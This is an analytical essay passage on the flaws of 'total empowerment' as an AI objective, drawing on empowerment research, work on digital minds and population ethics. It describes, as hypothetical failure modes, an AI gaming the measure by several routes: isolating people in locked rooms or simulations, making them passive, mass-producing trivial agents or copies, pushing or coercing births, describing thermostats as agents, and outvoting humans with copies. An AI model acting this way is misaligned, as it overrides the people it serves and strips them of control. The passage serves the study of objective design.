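When the population is fixed, summing empowerment has the advantage of counting the harm that helping one person does to another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user in small grids that also contained a bystander. Depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander had less control than when the assistant acted at random in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts. Some assistants blocked her goal or left her trapped in a corner. In a preliminary test, the assistant instead maximized the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, maximizing the sum raised her empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

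An AI that can also change where agents live can avoid these losses by separating them. In the table, ten agents have 0.75 bits together and 20 bits apart. In the 1,000-unit example, moving ten people from one shared variable to ten private ones would raise their total from 1.5 bits to 66.4 without creating anyone. The private surroundings could be isolated simulations, distant settlements or locked rooms with one lamp each.

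Isolation remains worthwhile even when it uses most of the resources. Suppose a separate world for a second agent takes 936 of the 1,000 units. Upkeep for the two agents takes 2 more, which leaves each agent with 31 units and 5 bits. Their total of 10 bits is slightly more than the 9.97 bits that one agent would have with all the resources.

The same choice can arise without an AI imposing it. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that agents seeking their own empowerment may divide a world into private niches, with each agent keeping to its own toy. People who lived this way would lose a great deal, including help from others, like the help the weaker pendulum needed from its neighbour to get upright. But an AI could replace some of that help with machines inside each private world, and the other benefits of company are not part of the total empowerment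 it maximizes.

Separation is also unnecessary if the other agents are predictable. If channel capacity is calculated from the likely behaviour of others, which Heitzig and Potham's measure also uses, two people who never touch their switches on the staircase would have 1 bit each, because each could change the lamp while the other did nothing. The total would be 2 bits, even though they could not both use that control. An AI could therefore raise its score by making people passive.

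A physics model shows that such a score can be high even when agents rarely use their control. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2024) treats each site in a simulated magnet as an agent that can flip its direction or leave it alone, and that senses how well it matches its four neighbours. If the neighbours are split two against two, flipping doesn't change what the site senses, so the site has 0 bits of empowerment. Otherwise it has 1 bit. With no coupling between sites, the average is 0.625 bits. Strong coupling lines up the neighbours and brings the average close to 1 bit, but it also means that sites hardly ever flip. Crowding doesn't lower the score in this model, because only one site acts at a time while its neighbours hold still.

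The assumption about how the bystander moves also affected the assistants. When Yang and colleagues gave assistants the power to freeze her, one that tried to infer the user's goals disempowered her in 96 per cent of layouts, while one that maximized the user's empowerment disempowered her in 27 per cent. They suggest that the second assistant had little reason to freeze her because it calculated empowerment as if she moved at random. If it had used her actual movements, freezing her could have raised the user's score.

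### Control over an echo

Agents can also raise each other's scores without accomplishing anything. Belikov describes two agents that take turns sending messages from a fixed alphabet. If the second always answers predictably, for instance by repeating each message, the first completely controls what it will perceive next, and its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of possible messages. The same is true with the roles reversed, so both agents can reach the maximum while exchanging arbitrary symbols.

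With 1,024 possible messages, each agent has 10 bits of empowerment. In the 1,000-unit example, an agent would need 1,023 units beyond upkeep to gain that much, which is more than the entire budget. But ten binary digits are enough to write any of these messages, and each further digit adds another bit. The AI would therefore create more pairs only once its agents could not handle longer messages.

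An agent can also score well without a partner. In another of Belikov's examples, an agent does so by writing random symbols in a notebook. Useful conversation also gives people control over what they hear next, and the measure does not distinguish it from an exchange of nonsense. Belikov proposes limits on energy as one remedy, since agents that use energy for each reply may stop replying. But an AI that designed the agents to maximize total empowerment could make them reply every time.

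### When crowding limits creation

Crowding stops an AI from creating agents only if newcomers have to act on things that others already control. A designer might force this by counting only control over something that cannot be divided, such as which laws a town adopts. The first few powerful newcomers would then lower the total. Weak ones might still raise it, but each would add less than the last, until the gain no longer made up for the resources needed to maintain them. Crowding would also stop creation if providing separate surroundings used up more bits than it added, but the 936-unit example suggests that this loss would have to be extreme when the alternative is a single shared variable.

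In other cases, crowding mainly affects where the AI puts new agents. The AI would place them far apart, in simulations or in separate locked rooms, and their number would depend on resources, as in the calculation that gave 368. Counting only control over the physical world would exclude agents whose actions have no effect outside a simulation, but it would still include agents in locked rooms.

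A designer could also replace the sum with joint capacity, the amount that all the agents can determine together. This would correct the double counting on the staircase, making the total 1 bit. But for agents in separate worlds, joint capacity equals the sum, so the AI would have the same reason to create them and keep them apart.

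## Which agents are cheapest to create: programs, copies, organisms and children

In the 1,000-unit example, every agent needs 1 unit for upkeep and turns further units into control at the same rate, so the kind of agent doesn't matter. Real candidates differ enormously in both respects. An AI maximizing total empowerment would create whichever kind yields the most bits for the resources it uses. It would create another kind only if the designer's test of agency excluded the most efficient kind or a material needed to make it ran out.

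### Simple programs

A register is a small piece of computer memory that holds one number. A 64-bit register can hold any of 2^64 numbers, or about 18 billion billion. A program that can write any of these numbers and then read the register has reliable control over 2^64 outcomes, which is 64 bits of empowerment. It needs eight bytes of memory, a few instructions and very little electricity, and it gains this control within a fraction of a second.

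An agent would need about 18 billion billion units to reach 64 bits on the example's curve. The ten original people have a total of 66.4 bits, so two programs with 64 bits each have more than they do, and nine have more than the best population of 368 agents. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has room for 2 billion 64-bit registers, or 128 billion bits, leaving aside the space for the programs themselves. If each of 8 billion people had 40 bits, humanity's total would be 320 billion bits, which is less than the memory of three such laptops.

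The formula for channel capacity contains no term for experience, goals or intelligence. Heitzig and Potham's measure does refer to goals, but only to goals that someone might have. If a designer applied this measure to a program that stores a target number and copies it into the register, the program would again have 64 bits, because it could achieve any of 2^64 possible goals with certainty.

A short horizon distorts comparisons of empowerment, so the program might seem to score well only because the calculation looks one step ahead. Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment throughout a maze of 100 cells. With a horizon of one step, an agent in a tiny closed room can have as much empowerment as one in an open field, because neither can get further than the next cell. With five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most confined places to 5.52 in the most open. If the horizon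 is long enough for the agent to reach every cell from anywhere, its empowerment is log2 100, or 6.64 bits, wherever it starts.

A program that has a single 64-bit register and reads only the final number has 64 bits of empowerment whether it writes once or a thousand times, so a longer horizon does not help it. A person can do far more in a year than in a second, so a longer horizon raises her empowerment relative to the program's. Suppose she makes one two-way choice every second for 16 hours a day, and each choice leaves a separate trace that she can later sense. Over a year she has 21 million bits. But 2.6 megabytes of memory can hold the same number of bits, and an ordinary computer can fill that much memory in well under a second. With a longer horizon, each program needs more memory, but that memory still costs very little compared with a person's upkeep.

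Richer sensors also raise the figure. If an agent senses a record of everything it has done, every sequence of actions produces a different reading, so its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sequences. An agent with five possible moves then gains 2.32 bits per step even if it only walks into a wall, and the register program gains 64 bits per write. Salge and colleagues call the general problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Agents that can do and sense everything have the same empowerment in every situation, so the measure cannot distinguish good situations from bad ones.

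A designer could instead restrict the sensors to changes that a person could see across a room. The AI would then have to connect its programs to something visible, such as a row of 64 blocks that small motors can turn over. The blocks take more resources to build than a register but still give 64 bits. To exclude such programs, the designer would have to add another requirement, for example that an agent must have a mind.

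### Copies

A digital mind is an AI or an emulated brain that runs on a computer. Copying one requires hardware and energy but no new design. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a copy is complete as soon as it starts running, whereas people need nine months to produce a baby. The copy also has all the skills of the original, so how much it can control depends only on what the AI gives it to act on.

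Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to need far fewer resources than people. They consider a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, so each mind uses 1/120 as much energy as a person. If upkeep in the 1,000-unit example is 1 unit for a person and 1/120 of a unit for a copy, the population that maximizes total empowerment rises from 368 people to about 7,100 copies, each with 0.18 bits of empowerment.

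If an AI runs 100 identical copies of a mind, without any randomness, in 100 identical simulated rooms with 8 doors each, every copy will choose the same door. Each copy still has 3 bits of empowerment, for a total of 300, because channel capacity covers every action an agent could take. Joint capacity, which corrected the double counting in the staircase lamp example, is also 300 bits, because it too lets each copy's action vary separately.

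Counting only the actions that the copies will actually take would not solve the problem, because a mind without randomness will take one particular action in a known situation and would therefore have 0 bits of empowerment. So would any sufficiently predictable person. A designer could instead treat the 100 copies as making one shared choice, which would reduce the total to 3 bits. But the AI could get around this by painting the rooms 100 different colours. The shared mind could then respond differently to each colour, making 100 separate choices for a total of 300 bits.

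Philosophers also disagree about whether duplicates have separate experiences. In *Quantity of experience* (2006), Nick Bostrom argues that two brains in identical states have two streams of experience, a view he calls Duplication. He calls the opposing view, that there is only one stream, Unification.

His ethical argument is that, under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain. Torturing someone would also add none if an exact match for the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. If the universe is infinite, as it may well be, chance has almost certainly produced every possible brain state somewhere, so nobody could ever cause any pain or pleasure that did not already exist.

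Bostrom also argues that if identical experiences count only once, we lose a natural explanation of how anyone learns from observation. In an infinite universe, most observers who measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation get the correct figure of about 2.7 kelvin, but a few get 3.1 because something has gone wrong. A reading of 2.7 supports the correct theory because it is much more frequent. Counting identical experiences only once would remove this difference in frequency.

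Arnold Zuboff defends Unification with a thought experiment. Two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table receive the same inputs while a surgeon swaps matching pieces until all the matter has changed sides. As Bostrom reconstructs the argument, someone who started at one end did not move at any particular step, yet finishes at the other end, so she must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams of experience throughout, and that it doesn't matter whether we say the brains changed places.

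Bostrom's arguments are more convincing for pain than for control. A second copy in agony plausibly makes the world worse, but it is less clear that the world gains much when a second copy deliberates in the same way and opens the same door. Total empowerment does not depend on experience, so it would count both copies whichever side is right.

Bostrom also asks when one mind becomes two. He imagines taking a computer that runs a mind, inserting insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, and then pulling the halves apart. He concludes that a second stream of experience begins when the insulation is inserted, because from then on each half could respond to different inputs on its own. He argues that some partly divided computers could even produce a fractional number of experiences. Channel capacity distinguishes agents on similar grounds, so if an AI split the register program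 and its register in this way, the total would rise from 64 to 128 bits with hardly any new material.

A rule that counts exact duplicates as one agent would stop excluding copies as soon as something different happened to each of them. If the rule instead counted each person once, the AI would have to decide whether a copy is a new person or another instance of the original, which Shulman and Bostrom regard as unclear.

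### Engineered organisms

If only living things counted, the AI would have to grow its agents. *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021) describes clusters of frog cells that assemble more clusters from loose cells around them. The researchers let about 3,000 stem cells from frog embryos form a ball, which grew tiny beating hairs and began to swim. They put 12 of these balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose cells. As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles, and piles of at least 50 cells could develop over five days into new swimming balls.

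The researchers moved the offspring to a fresh dish with more loose cells and repeated the process. Each generation was smaller than the last, until the offspring could no longer swim. In four of five trials the balls produced one generation, and in the fifth they produced two. No offspring formed in dishes without swimmers, so the parents' movement was necessary.

Kriegman and colleagues then used a computer search to find a better shape for the parents. Each run began with 16 random shapes and simulated a dish with nine copies of each. The search scored a shape by the number of generations it produced, plus a fraction for how close the largest final pile came to the size needed for another generation. It kept the better shapes, altered them at random and tested them again. In 49 separate runs, the search often produced a half-doughnut, shaped like a thick C, whose narrow mouth gathered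 loose cells.

The team made the half-doughnuts by hand, with surgical forceps and a fine heated wire. In three trials, the half-doughnuts produced 2, 3 and 4 generations, an average of 3, compared with 1.2 for the balls. A fungal infection cut short the trial with 2. Three trials are very few, but the difference was statistically significant. The offspring were balls rather than half-doughnuts, but they were larger than usual, which apparently gave the lineage a better start.

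An AI that followed this route would need embryos, dishes, clean salt solution and about a week for each generation. How much control it would gain depends on what it treats as an action. The clusters have no nervous system and mostly swim in spirals. A cluster has 0 bits if the AI treats this swimming as physics, and 2 bits if it treats it as a choice among four directions. In the second case, 32 clusters would match one 64-bit register for the 10 to 14 days before they fall apart.

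Later work has produced other organisms of this kind. Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues (2025), in *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, studied clusters that build themselves from adult human airway cells and move on their own. A rule that defined humans by their cells or DNA might count these clusters as human. Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks*, added developing nerve cells to frog-cell clusters and called the result neurobots. Silver (2026) reports in *Scientists Create “Neurobots”* that the nerve cells formed active networks and that neurobots moved more than clusters without nerve cells, often in repeating patterns. A drug that affects brain activity changed the movement of the two groups differently, which suggests that the nerve cells influenced how neurobots moved. A test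 that required a nervous system would therefore exclude the original frog-cell clusters but might not exclude neurobots.

In July 2026, the University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) announced SpudCell, which researchers assembled from nonliving components. SpudCell grows, copies its DNA and divides, but Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) describes it as not alive by any definition. It needs a constant supply of food and ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* (Youmshajekian, 2026) reports that it falters after about five divisions, when only about 30 per cent of the cells have a full copy of the original genome.

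None of these researchers used an empowerment objective. The search by Kriegman and colleagues comes closest to an incentive to create new agents, because it rewarded designs for producing further generations, but it controlled nothing outside its simulation. For now, organisms are slow and expensive to make compared with programs, so an AI would have little reason to make them unless a rule required living agents.

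### Children

A rule that counts only human beings would exclude programs, frog cells and, on most readings, digital copies, but it would include every new child. A child needs parents, nine months of pregnancy and about two decades of food, care and teaching. A newborn can influence very little, so most of the control she adds to the total comes many years after the AI has to act.

Discounting future control therefore counts against children more than against other new agents. If the weight given to control falls by 3 per cent each year, a bit 20 years away has a weight of 0.97^20, or about 0.54. The table compares a digital copy that has 1 bit for 80 years with a child who has no control until age 20 and then 1 bit until age 80. The last two columns show the total discounted weight of the years in which the agent has its bit.

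| Discount per year | Weight of a bit 20 years away | Child | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 60 | 80 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 37 | 55 |
| 3% | 0.54 | 15 | 30 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 1.2 | 10 |

Discounting can also determine whether a child raises the total. Suppose the ten people in the example receive 1,000 units every year, and an eleventh person takes an equal share from birth. For 20 years the others lose 1.4 bits a year between them while she has none. For the next 60 years the total is 5.1 bits a year higher than without her. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the gain is 78 bits and the loss is 21, so the AI would favour the birth. It would not at 10 per cent, when the gain is 6 bits and the loss is 12. The gain and loss are equal at about 7.4 per cent.

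A child who uses less than a full share would still be worth creating at somewhat higher discount rates. A designer could remove the incentive to create children by choosing a high enough rate, but the AI would then give little weight to anyone's future. At 10 per cent, it would barely count the harm if a person alive today lost all her control in 20 years.

An AI that needed parents to create children would have to influence people's decisions. Some people want children but cannot have them because of infertility, a dangerous pregnancy or the cost of a home. Removing such an obstacle gives a couple the choice of whether to have a child, which is worth 1 bit of empowerment to them even if they decide against it. An AI that counted only people who are already alive would therefore also have a reason to help them.

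Pressing people to have children reduces their control. If an AI took away contraception and a birth became certain, the couple would lose that 1 bit, so an AI that counted only existing people would have a reason not to take it away. An AI maximizing the total would compare the loss with the child's future control. In the example, her net contribution of 5.1 bits a year, discounted at 3 per cent a year, still counts as 2.8 bits when she is 20, and it continues for decades. The AI would therefore favour coercion unless it did much more damage to the parents' other options.

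Persuasion may not lower the parents' score. An AI could flatter couples who have large families, or arrange for everyone to see happy babies several times a day. This might change most couples' choices without removing any of their options, so their channel capacity would stay the same. A rule that defined coercion as a loss of options would permit this kind of persuasion.

The designer could count only people who exist when the AI starts, but Cannell noted that the AI might then try to end reproduction.

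### Formal tests of agency

To exclude agents that are easy to create without relying on a fixed list of individuals, an AI needs a test that it can apply to anything in the world. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a test based only on behaviour. The test compares a description of a system as a device, which follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, with a description of it as an agent, which tries to optimize a function. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent. The paper illustrates the test with the path of an object in a small grid world.

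*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A program that writes numbers into a register regardless of their effect would fail this test. With a few more lines of code, it could try two buttons, remember which one lights a lamp and keep pressing that one. This version would plausibly pass, because it would learn to press the other button if someone swapped the wires.

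In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) question whether any such test gives a single answer. They start from the conditions that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each condition depends on a choice by the observer. A person with a stick can be counted as one system or two. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as having that temperature as its goal, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, so an observer needs some further principle to decide which goals are meaningful. Under the definition by Kenton and colleagues, whether a system counts as an agent can also depend on which variables the causal model includes.

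Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition and proof for later. They mention that one could choose among descriptions by preferring those that best explain or predict what a system does. A designer needs only one good choice, so their argument does not rule out a usable test. But it does mean that if an AI could make the choice itself, it might raise its score by describing existing thermostats as agents, without creating anything.

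Recent papers propose more explicit requirements. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires an agent to have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals by planning over several steps, and remember the environment's state between interactions. These conditions exclude a basic chatbot, but a toy robot that maps a room, plans a route and stacks blocks could meet them all. An agent's goal could be trivial. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a digital mind that wants a particular red button pressed at least once.

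*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) lists five elements of agency: standing intent, perception of a situation, judgement of what is significant, selection of actions within constraints, and revision in response to feedback. A system qualifies as an agent even if it has some of these only partially, so a minimal agent would take fewer resources to build.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that mimicry can pass behavioural tests for agency, and bases its own condition on the mechanisms inside a system. This could exclude a program that merely looks up the responses an agent would give. But although every agent meets a necessary condition, some things that are not agents may meet it too. If a designer used this condition to decide what to count as an agent, the AI could create whichever of those things took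 the fewest resources to make.

A test of agency works best on systems that nobody built to pass it. If an AI gains bits for every system that passes, it has a reason to find the kind that takes the fewest resources to create and make as many as it can. A stricter test would increase the resources needed for each agent and so reduce the number worth creating. But any test precise enough to program also defines the minimum that the AI has to build, and the AI would add features beyond that minimum only if they produced more bits.

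## Digital minds in large numbers, and what remains for humans

A designer who counts only agents with minds would exclude register programs, but an AI could still raise total empowerment by running many copies of a digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom asked how such copying would affect people's claims on the world's resources. Their argument is about welfare, but part of it also holds for control.

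### Why digital minds could have stronger claims than people

The argument assumes that computers could run minds whose interests matter morally at least as much as ours. People turn resources into wellbeing inefficiently because their lifespans and capacity for joy are limited, and they need a complicated set of conditions to do well. Engineers could design digital minds without most of these limits, so the same energy or money could produce far more wellbeing if it went to digital minds. When resources are scarce, most moral views give some weight to who would benefit most. Digital minds could therefore have stronger claims to resources than people, and meeting those claims impartially could leave people with very little.

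Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. The idea goes back to 1974, when the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that gains more from every sacrifice than others lose. A single life millions of times better than ours is hard to picture, but Derek Parfit pointed out that a large enough population has a similar effect.

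The table lists the nine ways Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could surpass people. The last column shows how each applies to empowerment.

| Dimension | How it could raise welfare per unit of resource | Does it raise empowerment too? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Exact copies in little time, given hardware | Yes, each copy adds its own bits |
| Cost of living | No need for food, housing or medicine | Yes, through lower upkeep |
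| Subjective speed | Thought thousands, perhaps millions, of times faster than ours | Yes, if control is measured per calendar year |
| Hedonic skew | More time in pleasure and less in pain | No |
| Hedonic range | Pleasures beyond any that a human brain can produce | No |
| Inexpensive preferences | Desires that are trivially easy to satisfy | No |
| Preference strength | Desires stronger than any person's | No |
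| Objective goods | More knowledge, achievement and friendship | Partly, since knowledge widens what a mind can do |
| Mind scale | Minds much smaller or larger than ours, if those are more efficient | Yes, and the logarithm favours small ones |

Pleasure makes no difference to empowerment, because a mind in constant bliss that can affect nothing has 0 bits of it. Having desires that are easy to satisfy makes no difference either. A mind that wants only for at least fourteen stars to exist already has everything it wants, but it has no control over the stars.

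Thinking speed does affect how much a mind can control. The person who made a choice every waking second had 21 million bits over a year, and a digital mind that thought a thousand times as fast could have 21 billion. Shulman and Bostrom expect the gains from extra speed to be roughly proportional to the extra hardware at first. One mind at double speed would then control about as much as two at normal speed and need about the same hardware. An AI could therefore raise the total by speeding up existing digital minds instead of creating more, but it could not do the same for people with biological brains.

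Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether, as minds get larger, welfare grows faster or slower than the resources needed to build them. If it grows more slowly, vast numbers of tiny minds produce the greatest total welfare, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones do. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of human size were the most efficient. The logarithmic curve in the 1,000-unit example favours small minds because control grows more slowly than the resources used once upkeep is met.

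### How fast copies could multiply

If a population of digital minds starts with one copy and doubles every month, it reaches 8.6 billion after 33 months, which is more than the world's 8 billion people. Starting with 1,000 copies would bring this forward by only ten months. A human population growing by 1 per cent a year takes about 70 years to double once.

Doubling every month means growing 4,096-fold in a year, far faster than hardware grows. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

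However, a growing population of copies could first use existing hardware. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once using the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using a cheaper one, DeepSeek V4 Pro. They count each continuously running session of a model as one agent, and base the number of chips on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the 1.9 billion figure as an upper bound.

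Li and Bye also give the lower estimate in working hours, as the equivalent of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. At 40 hours a week each, that equals about 33 million to 167 million agents running day and night. A population that started with one copy and doubled monthly would outgrow this capacity after 25 to 28 months, or after 31 months if the agents ran on the cheaper model. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year after 2027, it could support 8 billion agents about 11 months later on the cheaper model, and two and a half to three and a half years later on the best models.

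Electricity would limit the number of agents less on newer chips than on older ones. According to Nvidia's figures in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, one megawatt can support 61,400 agents on GB300 chips, compared with 2,600 on the older H200. The GB300 figure works out to about 16 watts per agent, so 8 billion agents would need 130 gigawatts, roughly the output of 130 large nuclear reactors.

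These calculations assume that the copies get all the available hardware, which other users also want. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. The calculations also count each language model session as a mind, which it may not be. A mind with human abilities and a lasting memory might need more or less hardware than a session does.

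### What specialists expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and considered only those that could benefit or suffer at least roughly as much as a typical human. The median participant put the probability that such minds are possible at 90 per cent, and that they would exist at 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

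Participants then estimated how quickly the combined welfare capacity of digital minds would grow, assuming the first one was a machine-learning system created by 2040. Welfare capacity is how much a being can benefit or suffer, so the combined total corresponds only loosely to the number of minds.

| Combined welfare capacity equal to | Median years after the first digital mind | Mean years, leaving out "never" |
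|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 | 12.9 |
| 1 million humans | 2 | 33.2 |
| 1 billion humans | 5 | 89.2 |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 | 497.6 |

The medians imply a doubling about every 1.2 months for the first two years, close to the monthly doubling above, and then about every 3.6 months up to a billion. The means are much higher because a few participants expected growth to take centuries or longer. Participants' reasons for fast growth included that companies could run many copies of the first digital mind on the hardware that trained it. Their reasons for slow growth included weak demand, government bans and unwillingness to create a population that might matter more than our own.

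Most participants did not expect super-beneficiaries to account for much of digital minds' welfare. The median estimate was that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity would account for 7.5 per cent of it after ten years. If the participants are right, most of the growth in digital welfare would come from there being more minds. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important, and they advise caution with all the figures.

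*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) avoids the question of consciousness by counting AI systems with enough observable traits, such as consistent goals, a stable personality and flexible intelligence. Shiller concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of these systems by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though a 95 per cent confidence interval would span several orders of magnitude. In the median forecast, most are virtual friends, secretaries and characters in computer games. If one model on one cluster of chips served as a virtual friend to each of a hundred people, Shiller would count a hundred minds.

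Shiller expects demand to limit the number of digital minds more than hardware does, because people will want only so many digital companions and assistants. Demand would not limit an AI that maximized total empowerment, since each additional mind would add to the total whether or not anyone had a use for it. The AI would stop creating them only when it ran out of hardware or of things for the minds to control.

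### If income and votes go by headcount

Suppose a government divides 1,000 units equally among the ten people in the example and a growing population of copies. Each person needs 1 unit to live, and each copy needs 1/120 of a unit. If the copies start from one and double every month, they outnumber the people after four months. After ten months there are 1,024 copies, and each share is 0.97 units, which is too little for a person to live on. The copies can keep multiplying until month 17, when the shares become too small for them as well.

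Shulman and Bostrom describe the same problem for a universal basic income. Equal payments would fall towards what a digital mind needs to survive, which is less than a human needs. Payments to whoever would benefit most would also go to digital minds, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year. Wages might not help, since companies could keep producing digital workers until pay fell to the cost of running one.

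If each digital mind also had a vote, the copies would soon control taxes, transfers and property rights. A person, company or AI could also choose a mind that shared its politics and run enough copies to win every election, and the original humans would have to live under the result. Digital minds may not get the vote soon. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey expected public support for full civil rights to remain limited ten years after the first digital mind.

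Total empowerment would hardly change if people lost political control in this way. If everyone else votes at random on a yes-or-no question, one vote among N carries about 0.46/N bits of control, because it matters only when the others are tied. All the votes together therefore carry about half a bit, however many voters there are. When 1,024 copies join the ten people, the people's combined control falls from about half a bit to less than 0.005 bits, and the copies gain nearly all the control the people lose.

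Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing a remedy by asking whether people would accept it for themselves in similar circumstances. If humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor, societies would probably limit reproduction, either with a quota of permits or by making parents pay a deposit large enough to support their children. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions might require them to share their vote with their duplicates. In the example, a person with 1,024 copies would share one vote with all of them, and the total would stay at ten votes. Similar rules for digital minds would not single them out for being digital.

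A special privilege for humans is harder to defend. States already favour their own citizens over foreigners in greater need, and one could extend this principle to our own species. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify racial oppression and the abuse of animals. Favouring members of our own communities would not reliably help humans either, because digital advisers and assistants might be closer to us than human strangers on the other side of the world.

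Another possibility is to create digital minds that want to protect human rights and property, and to ensure that they form a large majority. Designing a mind to consent to its own position may seem as objectionable as genetically engineering children to be obedient. Shulman and Bostrom answer that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, since it has no natural ones, and that they might be able to add respect for humans without causing inner conflict.

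Their proposed compromise gives 99.99 per cent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. For a total utilitarian, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think ordinary people might also find it more than 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. The compromise depends on that wealth. With 1,000 units, the human share would be a tenth of a unit, too little to keep one person alive. With 10 million units, the ten people would have the 100 units each they started with, and total empowerment would be only about 0.01 per cent below its maximum. An AI that strictly maximized the total would still not give up that 0.01 per cent, so whoever chooses its objective would have to build the compromise into it.

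### A separate claim for each group

In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) looks for a population axiology under which replacing humanity would make the world worse. He assumes that the resources needed for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much wellbeing. A principle he calls Beneficent Replacement holds that exchanging the human for the ten improves the world. Under this principle, repeating the exchange leads to a world without humans that is better than every world before it.

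The principle follows if we rank populations by total or average wellbeing. It also follows from prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for the worse off, for instance by adding the square roots of everyone's wellbeing. Ten beings, each with 100 times the human's wellbeing, would then together contribute 100 times as much as the human. The replacement is also acceptable on a critical-level view, which subtracts a fixed amount for each individual, unless that amount is far above even the super-beneficiaries' wellbeing.

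Hong first claims that every existing welfare-based theory recommends giving all resources to such AIs, but later concedes an exception. On strong person-affecting views, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Replacement is then not an improvement, because the new beings would not otherwise have existed. But it isn't worse either, because on these views the two populations are incomparable.

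His own proposal, Group Prioritarianism, gives priority to groups with less wellbeing in total. The value of an outcome is

O = g(wellbeing of super-beneficiaries) + g(wellbeing of humans)

where g is a curve that rises more and more slowly. If g is the square root and super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, the best division gives humans about 0.1 per cent of resources. If they are 10,000 times as efficient, it gives humans 0.01 per cent, as in the compromise above. If g is a logarithm, humans get about half.

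The formula also works for control, within limits. Suppose an AI divides 1,000 units between the ten people and a group of copies that need 1/120 of a unit each, and that it can choose the number of copies but not the number of people. A plain sum of empowerment would be highest with no people. If the AI instead adds the square roots of the two groups' total empowerment, the people get about 73 units and have 2.9 bits of empowerment each. If it adds the logarithms, they get about 240 units and have 4.6 bits each.

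Because the formula compares the groups' totals, it favours the people even though each copy has only about 0.18 bits. Hong discusses a similar case, in which a few royals have wonderful lives and an enormous population has lives barely worth living. The poor can then count as the better-off group, so adding one more royal with an acceptable life may be better than doubling the wellbeing of all the poor.

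Within each group, the score is still a sum. If the AI could also add people, then under the square-root version it would give the human group 294 units and divide them among 108 people, with 1.44 bits each. The human group would have more than before, but each of the original ten would have half as much control. As a possible remedy, Hong suggests changing how wellbeing adds up within a group, so that extra members count for less as the group grows.

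The result also depends on who defines the groups. If emulated human brains counted as human, the AI could fill the human group with them, because emulations need much less upkeep than people with bodies. Hong has no complete theory of which groups count, but he suggests looking for features that explain large differences in wellbeing and using our judgements about fair distribution to decide hard cases. An AI would have to learn those judgements from people, although empowerment was appealing largely because an AI could help without learning human values in detail.

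If the AI could create new groups, it could weaken the protection for humans. Dividing the copies into 100 equal groups would multiply the copies' square-root score by ten. The best share for the ten people would then fall from 73 units to about 16, leaving each person with 0.65 bits. If every individual were a separate group, the formula would become ordinary prioritarianism.

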